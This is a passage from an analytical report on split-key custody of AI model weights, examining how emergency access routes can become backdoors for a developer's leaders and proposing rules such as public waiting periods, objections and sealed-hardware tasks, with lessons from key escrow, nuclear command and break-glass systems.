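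PTI can therefore tolerate a veto that staff could bypass by drilling open the boxes, because they would be discovered in time to limit the damage. With model weights, footage of the drilling would show who had opened them but would not get the copy back. Keyholders whose veto has to hold against the developer need to keep their shares where the developer's staff cannot physically reach them.

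## Why a way round the keyholders can become a backdoor

PTI's emergency plan lets staff drill into the officers' boxes when too few officers can attend. Any scheme that must work without some of its keyholders needs a similar provision, and whoever can use it in an emergency can usually use it at other times. The provision is a backdoor if the people the scheme is meant to restrain, such as the developer's leaders, can use it to reach the weights without the keyholders' consent.

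The argument that this is hard to avoid has three premises:

1. A group can open the weights if it can use any one route to them, so the scheme is only as strong as its easiest route.
2. If access must survive the absence of any *f* of the *n* keyholders, then any *n*−*f* of them can open the weights by excluding the other *f*, because a silenced keyholder looks the same as an absent one.
3. The people who run a company can usually declare its emergencies.

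If all three hold, a route built for honest staff in a disaster may also be open to a chief executive whose request the keyholders have just refused.

### One easy route is enough

Under the six-of-nine rule, 84 different groups of six can open the weights. If the developer also keeps the whole key in a safe that the chief executive and the head of security can open together, those two can open the weights without any of the nine keyholders.

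If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of being under a conspirator's control, the conspirator has about a 1 in 870,000 chance of controlling at least six keyholders and a 1 in 400 chance of controlling both executives. Recruiting more keyholders or raising the quorum would not reduce the 1 in 400 chance.

The easiest route to the weights depends on who is trying to reach them. A foreign spy might find it easier to steal from six careless ministries than to enter a guarded building full of cameras. The chief executive already has a pass to the building, so that route may be easier for them.

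The backdoor risk applies to alternatives to the quorum, not to checks added on top of it. In the custody design of *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, validators and custodians both examine each request. Someone who corrupts only the validators still cannot gain access, because validators hold no shares.

### Why a lock cannot tell absence from exclusion

Suppose the designers want access to survive the loss of any four of nine keyholders. An earthquake cuts off four keyholders, the other five request the weights, and the hardware releases the weights. Now suppose the four are available and would refuse, but the other five, or whoever runs the network, block their messages. The hardware again receives five requests and nothing from the other four, so it releases the weights. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the evidence is identical in both cases.

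A scheme that survives *f* absences therefore needs more than *f* keyholders to block it. This is explicit in a six-of-nine rule, which survives three absences and lets any six keyholders overrule the other three. An emergency route becomes a problem when it has to survive more absences than the ordinary quorum does. If a model must remain usable after seven of nine governments disappear, any two governments can open it.

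More evidence can separate the two cases. A signed refusal proves that a keyholder is present, provided it arrives. Under the public challenge that Zhang and colleagues designed, anyone who wants to exclude an owner must keep her silent for about 24 hours. It also helps to give keyholders several independent channels for answering. If four keyholders each had three channels, and someone had an even chance of blocking each channel, the chance of silencing all four keyholders would be about 1 in 4,000. But arresting a keyholder blocks all three of her channels at once, so the real protection could be much weaker.

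The premise is therefore strictly true when the requesters control every channel for the full time the rules allow for an answer. Otherwise exclusion is possible but takes more effort. Phones have a related limitation. Zinkus (2021) notes that each protection against data extraction resists thieves and police alike, because it cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful access.

### Who can declare an emergency

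A company's leaders can usually declare its emergencies. This is a generalisation about how companies work and has not been measured, but there are good reasons to believe it, because the developer's staff run the servers and see the alarms first, while outsiders mostly learn of a crisis from the company's account of it. PTI's emergency committee follows the same pattern, with members drawn from PTI and ICANN.

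Leaders can also create the emergency they declare. They might ask to renew a standing approval so late that the keyholders have no time to consider it, then report that the service is about to fail. Or they could put off replacing lost shares until an ordinary absence leaves the scheme without a quorum.

A designer can make this premise false more easily than the other two, because the rules can give the decision to somebody outside the company. But an outsider who relies on the company for all the facts is a weak check, and a government with this power could abuse it.

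An emergency route is a backdoor for the leadership if the leaders can trigger it, directly or through people they control, and it needs no more keyholders than they can count on. If the route still needs four keyholders and the leaders can rely on only two, declaring an emergency will not give them access to the weights. The same route might still be a backdoor for a government that controls four.

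### The dispute over key escrow

Governments and cryptographers have argued about a similar problem with key escrow since the 1990s. In key escrow, a third party holds the means to decrypt data so that police can read the data when the law allows it.

The US National Security Agency designed an escrow system for telephone calls around the Clipper chip. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, explains that each call included its own key in encrypted form. Decrypting that key required a second key, unique to the chip, which the government would split between the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury. This resembled a two-of-two scheme, but both keyholders belonged to the same government. The split protected better against one corrupt official than against an administration that could direct both agencies.

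In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and nine other specialists argued that any key recovery system creates "a new and vulnerable path" to the data. Insiders might misuse it out of greed, ideology or fear of blackmail, and a rogue company or government might make the abuse routine. Splitting the key reduces the risk at extra cost, but the assembled key and the system that assembles it become new targets. US rules at the time also required an answer to government requests within two hours, day or night, which left little time to check a suspicious one.

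*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) had more evidence from working systems. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-wiretap function of a Vodafone Greece switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the NSA tested telephone switches with such functions, it found security problems in every one. The paper adds that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several keyholders, but that the police demand for rapid access makes both impractical.

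The Greek case is strong evidence that outsiders can exploit a route meant for lawful use. Clipper is weaker evidence because, as Monteiro notes, nobody found a flaw that exposed the encrypted data. The flaw that Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994 let users forge the data field and so keep the police out. Opposition to the plan centred on the harm it would do to innovation and to American companies, whose foreign customers were unlikely to buy products that the US government could decrypt.

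### Making access costly, limited or visible

Critics have found flaws in many escrow designs, but Monteiro cites Joan Feigenbaum's observation that nobody has shown that every possible design is unsafe. Monteiro also describes several attempts to design a safer system.

Stefan Savage's 2018 proposal would limit access to one phone at a time. Police would need to hold the phone for a set period and get the manufacturer's help, and the phone would display a notice that someone had tried to unlock it. Ray Ozzie had made a similar proposal without the waiting period or the notice. Eran Tromer quickly found that a criminal could exploit Ozzie's version by letting police seize a device that imitated a victim's stolen phone. The police would request the unlocking code in good faith and enter it, and the device would send it to the criminal. An emergency route to model weights has a similar weakness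 if a false alarm can lead an honest official to open it.

Others would make access expensive. *Crypto Crumple Zones* (Wright, 2018) presents this as an alternative to two absolutist positions, no access and complete access. Wright and Mayank Varia proposed that investigators should have to solve a costly computing puzzle for each message. According to *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019), the designers could set the price anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million per message. Varia said in Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018) that only law enforcement and nation states should be able to solve the puzzles.

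Cost deters mass surveillance because a government that wanted a million messages would pay at least $1 billion. But an AI developer needs to open its weights only once, and a $1 million bill would hardly deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler also doubted that expense alone would restrain a rich adversary, so their design makes access depend on other people as well. Each phone secretly picks other phones at random as its delegates. Custodians such as courts, universities and civil-rights groups must approve a request before police can identify the delegates, and police must then find enough of them in person. The custodians can approve access but cannot unlock anything themselves. A scheme for weights could likewise let someone confirm an emergency without giving them a key.

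Another restraint is to make every use of the route public. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) describes a design in which nobody can use the route without leaving an entry in a public log. Each entry can target only one device, and a board with legal powers checks that a genuine warrant supports it. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer) likewise proposes making access depend on publishing information about the warrant. This addresses a serious weakness of ordinary escrow, where a thief can use a stolen key without leaving a trace.

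Green and colleagues distinguish resisting abuse from making it impossible. They want people to detect abuse quickly and then change the keys, which would protect future messages. New keys would not retrieve a copy of the weights, so people need notice before anyone unlocks the weights, with enough time to stop it.

The design is also much harder to build for data that already exists. If officials publish the warrant before a message is sent, the sender's software can encrypt the message so that the officials can read it. For older messages, the paper proves that any such system requires a hard-to-build tool called extractable witness encryption, which would unlock data only for someone who could prove that the notice was public. Model weights are the harder case because the developer encrypts them long before any emergency. A developer could use secure hardware to check for the notice instead,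 but everyone would then have to trust the hardware.

### Which objections apply to weights

The 1997 report by Abelson and colleagues described a company's recovery of its own keys as usually a local matter among a few people who know each other, much like replacing a lost office key. Their 2015 paper noted that many companies already escrow the keys to their devices, and that the hard part is doing so worldwide. Several of their objections to key recovery therefore have little force for a single developer's weights.

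| Objection to government key escrow | Does it apply to model weights? |
|---|---|
| It creates a new path to the data. | Yes |
| Insiders can abuse it. | Yes, and the insiders may include the developer's leaders. |
| Urgency leaves little time to check requests. | Yes, for operations that cannot wait |
| Police want to use it without telling the key's owner. | No, the rules can require notice to every keyholder. |
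| Staff must verify requests from thousands of agencies. | No, requests would come from a few known people. |
| Frequent use exposes the keys to many employees. | Mostly no, because emergencies should be rare. |
| It keeps old messages readable after their keys should have gone. | No, the developer needs to keep the weights readable. |

Recovering access to model weights also differs from recovering a lost office key in who must watch for misuse. In an ordinary company, recovery helps the owner of the data, and the 1997 report calls the owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse. A developer owns its weights, but the keyholders are meant to restrain it, so they have to keep watch instead. They cannot do this if a recovery route works without their knowledge.

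### Weapons that must always work and never work

Nuclear planners faced a similar conflict. They wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never work otherwise. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they gave readiness priority.

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy halted the spread of American nuclear weapons among NATO allies, and engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory hurried to develop coded locks for the weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, describes the permissive action link as a cryptographic combination lock that prevents unauthorised use. It was originally meant to stop America's own allies, but it is also meant to stop enemies, terrorists, and American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure. Like a split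 key, the lock restrains people who already have custody of what it protects.

The locks did not remove the conflict. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorised launches. Installation was also slow, and in 1974 the defence secretary found that various tactical weapons still had no locks.

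People who put readiness first can also make a lock useless while leaving it in place. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that launch checklists required crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not contradict him. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair's account confused permissive action links with a separate kind of control. The story is therefore poor evidence about warhead locks, but if Blair was right, it shows that a control can remain in the procedures after it has stopped restraining anyone.

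### Eisenhower's advance delegation

Before those locks existed, President Eisenhower had to plan for being unreachable during an attack. If only he could authorise retaliation, he would be what split-key schemes call a blocking group of one, and an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing him or cutting his communications.

His solution was to give permission in advance. A 1956 policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (reproduced in The President and the Bomb), left the president to decide what authority to give beforehand. A draft authorisation from February 1957, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

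Eisenhower approved an authorisation in May 1957 and spent more than two years on the detailed instructions. Burr (2001), a historian who published the declassified instructions, shows how hard Eisenhower tried to keep them narrow. Only a few top commanders would receive them, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. These commanders could act only against a major attack, and only until they could reach the president or his successor. Eisenhower wanted to keep anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". In 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The National Security Archive adds that he did not want senior commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval.

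The permission was still broad. Burr points out that, apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without reaching the president.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes the 1959 instructions as describing an attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains an order to Strategic Air Command for the case where a nuclear attack had occurred and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. The order required the commander to authenticate the attack through procedures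 that the president had approved, so lost communications alone did not permit a strike.

In the Pacific, though, Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost its link with Washington for part of every day, so one of the conditions for using his authority was regularly met without any attack. He passed the authority to commanders one level down for use in similar circumstances, and some of their ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. A provision for the death or isolation of one man had thus given authority to officers several levels below him. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how widely the authority had spread.

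The chance of a mistake rises with the number of people authorised to act. Suppose each authorised commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being cut off and wrongly concluding that an attack has begun. With seven commanders, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 0.7 per cent a year. If each commander authorises five subordinates, 42 people can act and the chance rises to about 4.1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent.

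No commander is known to have used the authority. That is reassuring, but the arrangement was never tested by the major attack it was written for. One benefit was that killing the president would no longer have reliably prevented retaliation.

A rule that gives a developer's leaders authority over model weights whenever communications fail also gives them an incentive to make communications fail. They might want access badly, and they may run the network through which keyholders would object. A commander in the Pacific, by contrast, gained nothing from a broken link to Washington and had every reason to avoid a nuclear war.

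### Why leaving out an emergency route may not be safer

Without an emergency route, no leader could open the weights by declaring a disaster, but there would also be no planned way to regain access if too few shares survived. People who are locked out look for another way in, and the one they find often has fewer checks than a route designed in advance.

After the 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software for an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The software would disable the feature that erased the phone after repeated wrong passcodes. Apple contested the demand in public and in court. The FBI then announced that a third party had helped it get into the phone, so the courts never resolved the issue (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The FBI had permission to search the phone, but its method did not receive the scrutiny that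 the court case would have provided.

Other attempts put more people at risk. According to Monteiro, the FBI obtained an order for an email provider's private encryption keys to investigate Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA secrets. Such keys normally protect all of a provider's customers. Commentators also suspect that the NSA planted a weakness in Dual EC, a standard random-number generator. The weakness could have exposed a large amount of encrypted internet traffic. The British government ordered Apple to disable a form of encryption for data stored online, and Apple withdrew it from users in Britain.

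The iPhone case can also support the opposite conclusion, that an improvised route with few formal checks may still do less damage than a permanent one because it is difficult to use. The FBI's method needed physical possession of a phone and left other people's phones no weaker than before. Many opponents of escrow prefer this outcome. Monteiro cites the journalist Steven Levy's view that the state should rely on warrants and its own codebreaking instead of weakening everyone's systems.

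Sometimes a lockout has no workaround, as the owners of the frozen Parity wallets found. But a locked-out developer may be able to copy decrypted weights from the memory of running servers, have engineers attack the hardware, or get a government to order the keyholders to help. Staff who copied the weights from a server would bypass any notice, time limit or written reason that the keyholders had required.

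Leaders who fear a lockout may secretly keep a copy of the key when they first split it. This is the most dangerous improvisation, and it happens before any emergency. A scheme whose written rules include no emergency route may then have one that only its leaders know about.

Whether an official route is safer depends on how far it reduces that temptation. Suppose the chance that leaders keep a secret copy is 30 per cent without an official route and 10 per cent with one, and the chance that they misuse a copy they keep is 5 per cent. Without an official route, the risk of misuse is 1.5 per cent. With one, the risk from a secret copy falls to 0.5 per cent, so the official route lowers the total risk only if it adds less than 1 percentage point itself. These numbers are also invented, but the same comparison works with others. A route that leaders can open on their own word could easily add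 more risk than it removes. A developer might still accept somewhat more risk of misuse to avoid losing the weights for good, but it should count the extra risk against the route.

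## Rules that keep emergency access from becoming a backdoor

Suppose seven keyholders have shares and any four can open the weights. The designers fear that four of the seven might die or lose their shares, so they add an emergency route. Three keyholders may open the weights after a public wait of 14 days, unless two of the other four object.

| Keyholders asking | Others who object | Result |
|---|---|---|
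| 4 or more | Any number | Opens at once |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | Opens after 14 days |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | Stays shut |
| 2 or fewer | Any number | Stays shut |

In this four-of-eight scheme, a sealed device holds the eighth share. After three keyholders sign a request, the device waits 14 days, then contributes its share unless two or more objections have arrived. It uses the share without revealing it. Each keyholder signs objections with a separate key, so someone who has lost a share can still object.

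If four of the seven keyholders are dead, the three honest survivors can recover the weights after 14 days because nobody objects. If the four are alive and the other three collude, any two of the four can stop the recovery, so the colluders must keep at least three of them silent for the full 14 days.

If each share has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the emergency route cuts the yearly chance of lockout from 0.019 per cent to 0.0006 per cent. How much it raises the risk of compromise depends on how reliably keyholders respond to a notice. If each share also has a 5 per cent chance of falling under a conspirator's control, the conspirator gets a quorum in 0.019 per cent of years without the route. If each honest keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of missing the notice, the route adds only about 0.0002 percentage points to that figure. If the chance of missing it is 30 per cent,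 the route adds 0.03 points and makes a compromise about two and a half times as likely. The figures treat all these events as independent, but a conspirator would pick a moment when several keyholders were out of reach.

### Who declares the emergency

The three keyholders who want access should not also decide whether there is an emergency. In the example, the 14 days begin only after an outside panel confirms that an event on an agreed list has happened. The panel holds no key share, so it cannot unlock the weights itself.

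Hospitals have long experience of letting the person who wants access decide, because many record systems have a "break-the-glass" function that lets staff open a restricted file by declaring a need for it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found such use "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 per cent of users opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way. The two findings may come from the same logs. Neither shows how many openings were improper, because ordinary permissions may have been too narrow for the work.

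*Patient-centric health data sovereignty* (2023) describes a system for sharing health records that automatically grants a government body access to each file when a patient uploads it, without anyone having to declare an emergency. The paper defends this as fast and reliable, which it probably is, but the body can read any file even when there is no emergency. The same arrangement for model weights would give a backdoor to whoever controlled that body.

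Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers in *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* to define emergencies in advance and write down how to confirm each one. For example, administrators might check the main and standby sign-in services and declare an emergency only if both are down. AWS also recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure, because people are tempted to overuse a general one. For model weights, the defined emergencies might include the deaths of four keyholders and a fault in a device that stores four shares.

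An outside panel may know only what the developer tells it, so the list of emergencies should favour events the panel can check for itself, such as a death, over events visible only on the developer's servers. No list covers every disaster, but four keyholders can still open the weights for any reason they accept. The panel also needs deputies, because three surviving keyholders would be locked out if nobody on the panel could be reached.

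### Break-glass encryption

The waiting period treats silence as consent. Scafuro (2019), in *Break-glass Encryption*, worked out how this could help someone who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses her key. She has no secret left with which to prove who she is. But if a stranger asks for her files, she probably still has her key and can use it to refuse. The procedure is as follows:

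1. The cloud company sends the request to an alert address that the owner registered earlier.
2. It waits for an agreed time, during which the owner can approve or refuse.
3. If she does not answer, the company collects proof of her silence. On a public blockchain, the proof is a run of blocks after the request with no reply from her.
4. The company passes the request to a hardware token that the owner prepared in advance and that contains her key. The token decrypts the chosen file and encrypts it again for the person who asked, so the company cannot read it.
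5. The token produces a new copy of the stored file, marked as opened.

A dishonest company could hide the mark by showing the owner an older copy. To prevent this, the token regularly re-encrypts every file with the current time, and the owner treats an out-of-date copy as evidence of cheating. A marked file also contains the company's signature on the request, which the owner can show to others if she never authorised the mark.

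The token does not check whether the owner gave permission, so a dishonest company can open each file once without asking. The scheme guarantees only that the owner can find out and prove it. The company can also refuse to return the files, and the owner would then have to go to court. Scafuro assumes that the company has a reputation to lose, that nobody can tamper with the token or extract its key, and that the parties can rely on a public ledger or a trusted email provider. Scafuro calls the construction impractical and presents it as proof that the idea can work.

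For model weights, detecting abuse afterwards is too late, and bad publicity would not deter a leader who wanted to use them to seize power. The device in the seven-keyholder example must therefore verify that the silence is real before it contributes its share. To do this, it needs a trustworthy clock and an accurate copy of the public log, as does Zhang and colleagues' challenge to absent owners.

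Scafuro also notes that a group holding a split key can decrypt without the owner noticing. The ordinary four-keyholder route has the same weakness unless the shares are kept in devices that record every use.

Under consent by silence, an owner who is dead or incapacitated cannot object, so relatives or acquaintances who know her account name could get in. *SoK* (2024), a survey of logging in to encrypted services, calls this perhaps the biggest concern with such schemes. In the example, other keyholders can object in her place. If one of the four is dead and another in jail, the remaining two can still stop the request. The protection fails only if a third is also silent.

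The wait also means that a keyholder must act to refuse an emergency request. Under the ordinary rule, an undecided keyholder withholds consent by doing nothing, but during the wait, doing nothing helps the request succeed. The rules should tell undecided keyholders to object, and let the three apply again with better evidence.

### An alarm that insiders cannot suppress

The device should start counting the 14 days only when the notice appears in a public log that the developer does not run, because keyholders cannot object to a request they never hear about. *Acsesor*, a design for recovering lost secrets, similarly has guardians who can wait for a preset time before they respond, and it uses a ledger to make recovery auditable.

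AWS's *[AG.SAD.5] Implement break-glass procedures* recommends emergency roles that can bypass established controls and change safeguards, with alarms that go off when someone uses them. People with such powers can often access the alarm too, and might switch it off first unless the role is denied that access. In the example, the device could require the notice to appear in at least two of three logs run by different organisations in different countries. An insider would then have to corrupt two logs to start the clock without a public notice.

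Australia's national health database, My Health Record, shows that automatic alerts about emergency access can work and still achieve little. Patients can restrict access to their records with a code, and healthcare providers can override it in an emergency, which automatically notifies the agency that runs the system. *My Health Record Emergency Access*, a June 2024 report by the privacy regulator (OAIC), counts 6,557 overrides in 2022. The regulator surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override that year. Of the 222 that answered the question, 65 per cent said they had not used it. Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs.

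The survey found much less evidence of abuse than of inattention. Only 5 per cent of respondents gave only unauthorised reasons for using the function. The regulator concluded that misuse appeared limited but might be underreported, because organisations that did not know they had used the function could not report misusing it.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in 2019 that overrides had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Only 8.2 per cent of them involved a record with access restrictions, so most were unnecessary. The agency asked providers to explain every use. Some never replied, and some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

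Seven keyholders who receive one notice in several years are more likely to read it than a busy pharmacy is to study its logs. Still, someone should be assigned to phone each keyholder, and a keyholder who objects needs confirmation that the objection arrived. Enemies could also learn from a public notice that the scheme may be short of keyholders. To limit this, the public version can state only that three keyholders have applied and when the wait ends, while the other four receive the details privately.

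### One task on sealed hardware

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) limits emergency access to the smallest set of medical records relevant to the patient's condition. For example, a doctor treating an allergic reaction might see the patient's list of allergies but not a psychiatrist's notes.

A model normally needs all its weights to run, so the rules can limit what people do with the weights instead of dividing them this way. In the example, the three keyholders name one task, such as running a particular repair program for up to 72 hours. The device allows only sealed hardware running that program to use the key, and that hardware keeps the weights inside.

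*The Trusted Server* (2018) describes a machine that its operator seals before loading personal data for analysis. The designers included an intentional emergency "backdoor", a master key that they suggest splitting among third parties who must all cooperate. This guards well against a single dishonest party, but losing one part makes the key unusable. The key also opens the whole system, so access is not limited to a particular task.

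A ban on export can stay in force even when a flood threatens the only site that has the weights, because staff can copy the encrypted file to another site without the key. They need the key only to run the model there. Unknown faults are harder to handle because nobody can name the repair program in advance. The keyholders could give engineers a sealed workspace where they can run any program but send out only short reports. Honest engineers could then investigate the fault, but a dishonest one could also use the model for other purposes inside the workspace. Whether engineers run a program named in advance or use the sealed workspace, the hardware must resist physical attack by whoever owns the building.

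### Access that expires and shares that change

Emergency access to an Australian health record ends automatically after five days, according to the OAIC. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* similarly recommends temporary credentials for most security incidents, so that responders must reapply when their credentials expire.

The large cloud companies also advise customers to keep emergency administrator accounts, which do not expire. Microsoft recommends at least two, with permanent top-level powers and exemption from rules that could block sign-in. Google Cloud recommends two to five and advises customers to exempt at least one from access rules. It warns against using software to change the passwords automatically, because the software would need the same powers and would attract attackers. Both companies recommend alerts whenever someone uses one of these accounts.

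Microsoft describes a lockout that explains this preference for permanence. An organisation can require approval before any administrator's powers become active. If it names no approvers, only administrators whose powers are already active can approve requests, and if there are none, no requests can be approved.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against permanent emergency powers and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an account with this kind of elevated access. It proposes accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. But if the approvers are unavailable, the result is the lockout Microsoft warns about. The seven-keyholder scheme avoids both problems by keeping an emergency route always available but granting only temporary access each time it is used.

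The companies' advice is more useful for preventing lockout than for restraining leaders, because it is meant to help an organisation regain control of its own systems. Microsoft, for instance, asks for a review after each use of an emergency account but does not require a second person to approve it beforehand. The published guidance gives no figures on how often customers use or misuse these accounts.

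Ending emergency access after 72 hours stops a legitimate repair from turning into permanent access, though it cannot retrieve any copy of the weights already made. If the work is unfinished by then, a quorum of keyholders can approve an extension.

Three survivors are too few, so their first emergency task should be to restore the full group. Their three shares plus the device's share make four, enough to transfer the key to new keyholders. The device should give new shares only to successors whom the missing keyholders named in advance. Otherwise, the survivors could fill the four vacancies with friends and control the scheme. The developer should re-encrypt the weights after this transfer, as after any other transfer of the key.

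### Rehearsing the request and the objection

Microsoft advises customers to test emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. A test should confirm that authorised people can sign in and that the alerts work. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that, without these tests, an organisation might discover in a crisis that its credentials have expired or that somebody has disabled the accounts.

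AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* reports that a payments company tested its emergency route across more than 50 accounts before a large migration and had no lockouts. This is weak evidence because AWS sells the service, does not name the customer and does not compare it with a company that skipped the tests.

The seven keyholders should practise on a test file and also rehearse objecting, which ordinary recovery drills leave out. If all seven must answer a notice in each of four drills a year, the developer gets 28 results. It should see one or two missed notices a year if each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of missing one, and about eight if the chance is 30 per cent. These results roughly indicate whether the emergency route is safe enough to keep.

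Frequent drills can teach people to ignore alarms, and a thief could describe a real request as a drill. Microsoft advises telling security staff about a test beforehand, but an insider could send a similar message before a real request. In the example, the device itself should label each notice to show whether it concerns the test file or the weights. Keyholders should treat every notice about the weights as real, whatever anyone at the company tells them.

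### A chief executive who invents a crisis

Suppose the chief executive controls three keyholders and claims that foreign agents are about to destroy the model. He asks for emergency access to run a version without safeguards. The panel must first find that an event on its list has happened. If he deceives the panel, the device still publishes the notice, and any two of the other four keyholders can stop him.

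He might find it easier to persuade keyholders than to silence them. If a forged intelligence report convinces three of the four, or leaves them waiting for more information, the 14 days run out. Even then he gets only one named task on sealed hardware. That limits the damage, but the task itself could be harmful, so the panel should also check that it fits the emergency. An attack on a data centre may justify reloading the model elsewhere, but not running it without safeguards.

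A real war or internet shutdown would help someone misusing emergency access more than a forged report would, because it could keep several keyholders from responding at once. The device could pause the waiting period while the public logs are unreachable. This would also delay an honest recovery in the same disaster, but a longer wait for three surviving keyholders is usually less harmful than letting someone access the weights without the public knowing.

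The rules therefore handle the invented crisis fairly well, provided the chief executive controls neither the device nor the logs.

### Two keyholders who want concessions

Now suppose two keyholders refuse every request until the developer gives them a contract. They have little bargaining power while the other five can open the weights without them. They gain more if two of those five are unavailable, because the remaining three must then use the emergency route, which the pair can stop by objecting.

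If each of the other five keyholders has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, the pair can block access about 2.3 per cent of the time, rising to 8.1 per cent if that chance is 10 per cent. Requiring a third objection would stop the pair from blocking access in this situation, but three colluders would then have to keep only two of the other four keyholders from objecting, instead of three.

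Replacing lost shares promptly is a better remedy here than the emergency route, which is wrong for this case because a rule that overrode this pair would also override a principled refusal. The other side gains nothing by stalling until the fallback applies, because the objections still count on day 14.

After a real disaster, the emergency access route can create a new holdout problem. If four keyholders are dead, all three survivors have to sign, so any one of them can block access by refusing.

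### An attack that leaves one hour

The rules fail when the developer has to open the weights within an hour. Suppose attackers shut down the servers of a model that hospitals use, and the developer needs to reload it elsewhere. The emergency route takes 336 hours. The ordinary route needs four of the seven keyholders, and if each has an even chance of answering within the hour, there is only a 50% chance that enough of them will.

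Cutting the wait to one hour would ruin the protection. If each of the other four keyholders had the same 50 per cent chance of answering, at least three of them would stay silent 31 per cent of the time. Three colluders could also apply in the middle of the night, when the others are less likely to answer.

Approving narrow tasks in advance works better. Before a crisis, four of the seven keyholders could authorise the device to reload one exact version of the model on listed servers, for at most 72 hours, if the duty security officer and any one keyholder request it. At least one keyholder would answer within the hour more than 99 per cent of the time.

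Suppose such a list covers 80 per cent of urgent needs (an invented figure) and the other 20 per cent still require four keyholders. The developer would then fail to get access in time in about 11 per cent of urgent cases instead of 50 per cent. Without the list, an on-call rota that raised each keyholder's chance of answering to 80 per cent would reduce failures to about 3.3 per cent. Using both would reduce them to about 0.7 per cent. However, the attack might also cut off the keyholders' phones. The list would be less affected than the rota because it depends on reaching one keyholder instead of four.

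A dishonest executive could also exploit advance approval by faking an attack and triggering a listed task with the help of one keyholder and the duty officer. The list should therefore contain only tasks that would do little harm if someone started them without good reason. Reloading the version that the public was using that morning meets this test. Analysing the attackers' code with a version that has no safeguards may not meet it, although defenders might need to do this urgently.

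Advance approval therefore doesn't cover urgent work that nobody foresaw or that is too dangerous to approve ahead of time. If the developer cannot reach four keyholders within the hour, the weights stay locked, and the developer has to limit the harm by other means, such as disconnecting systems or using a different model.
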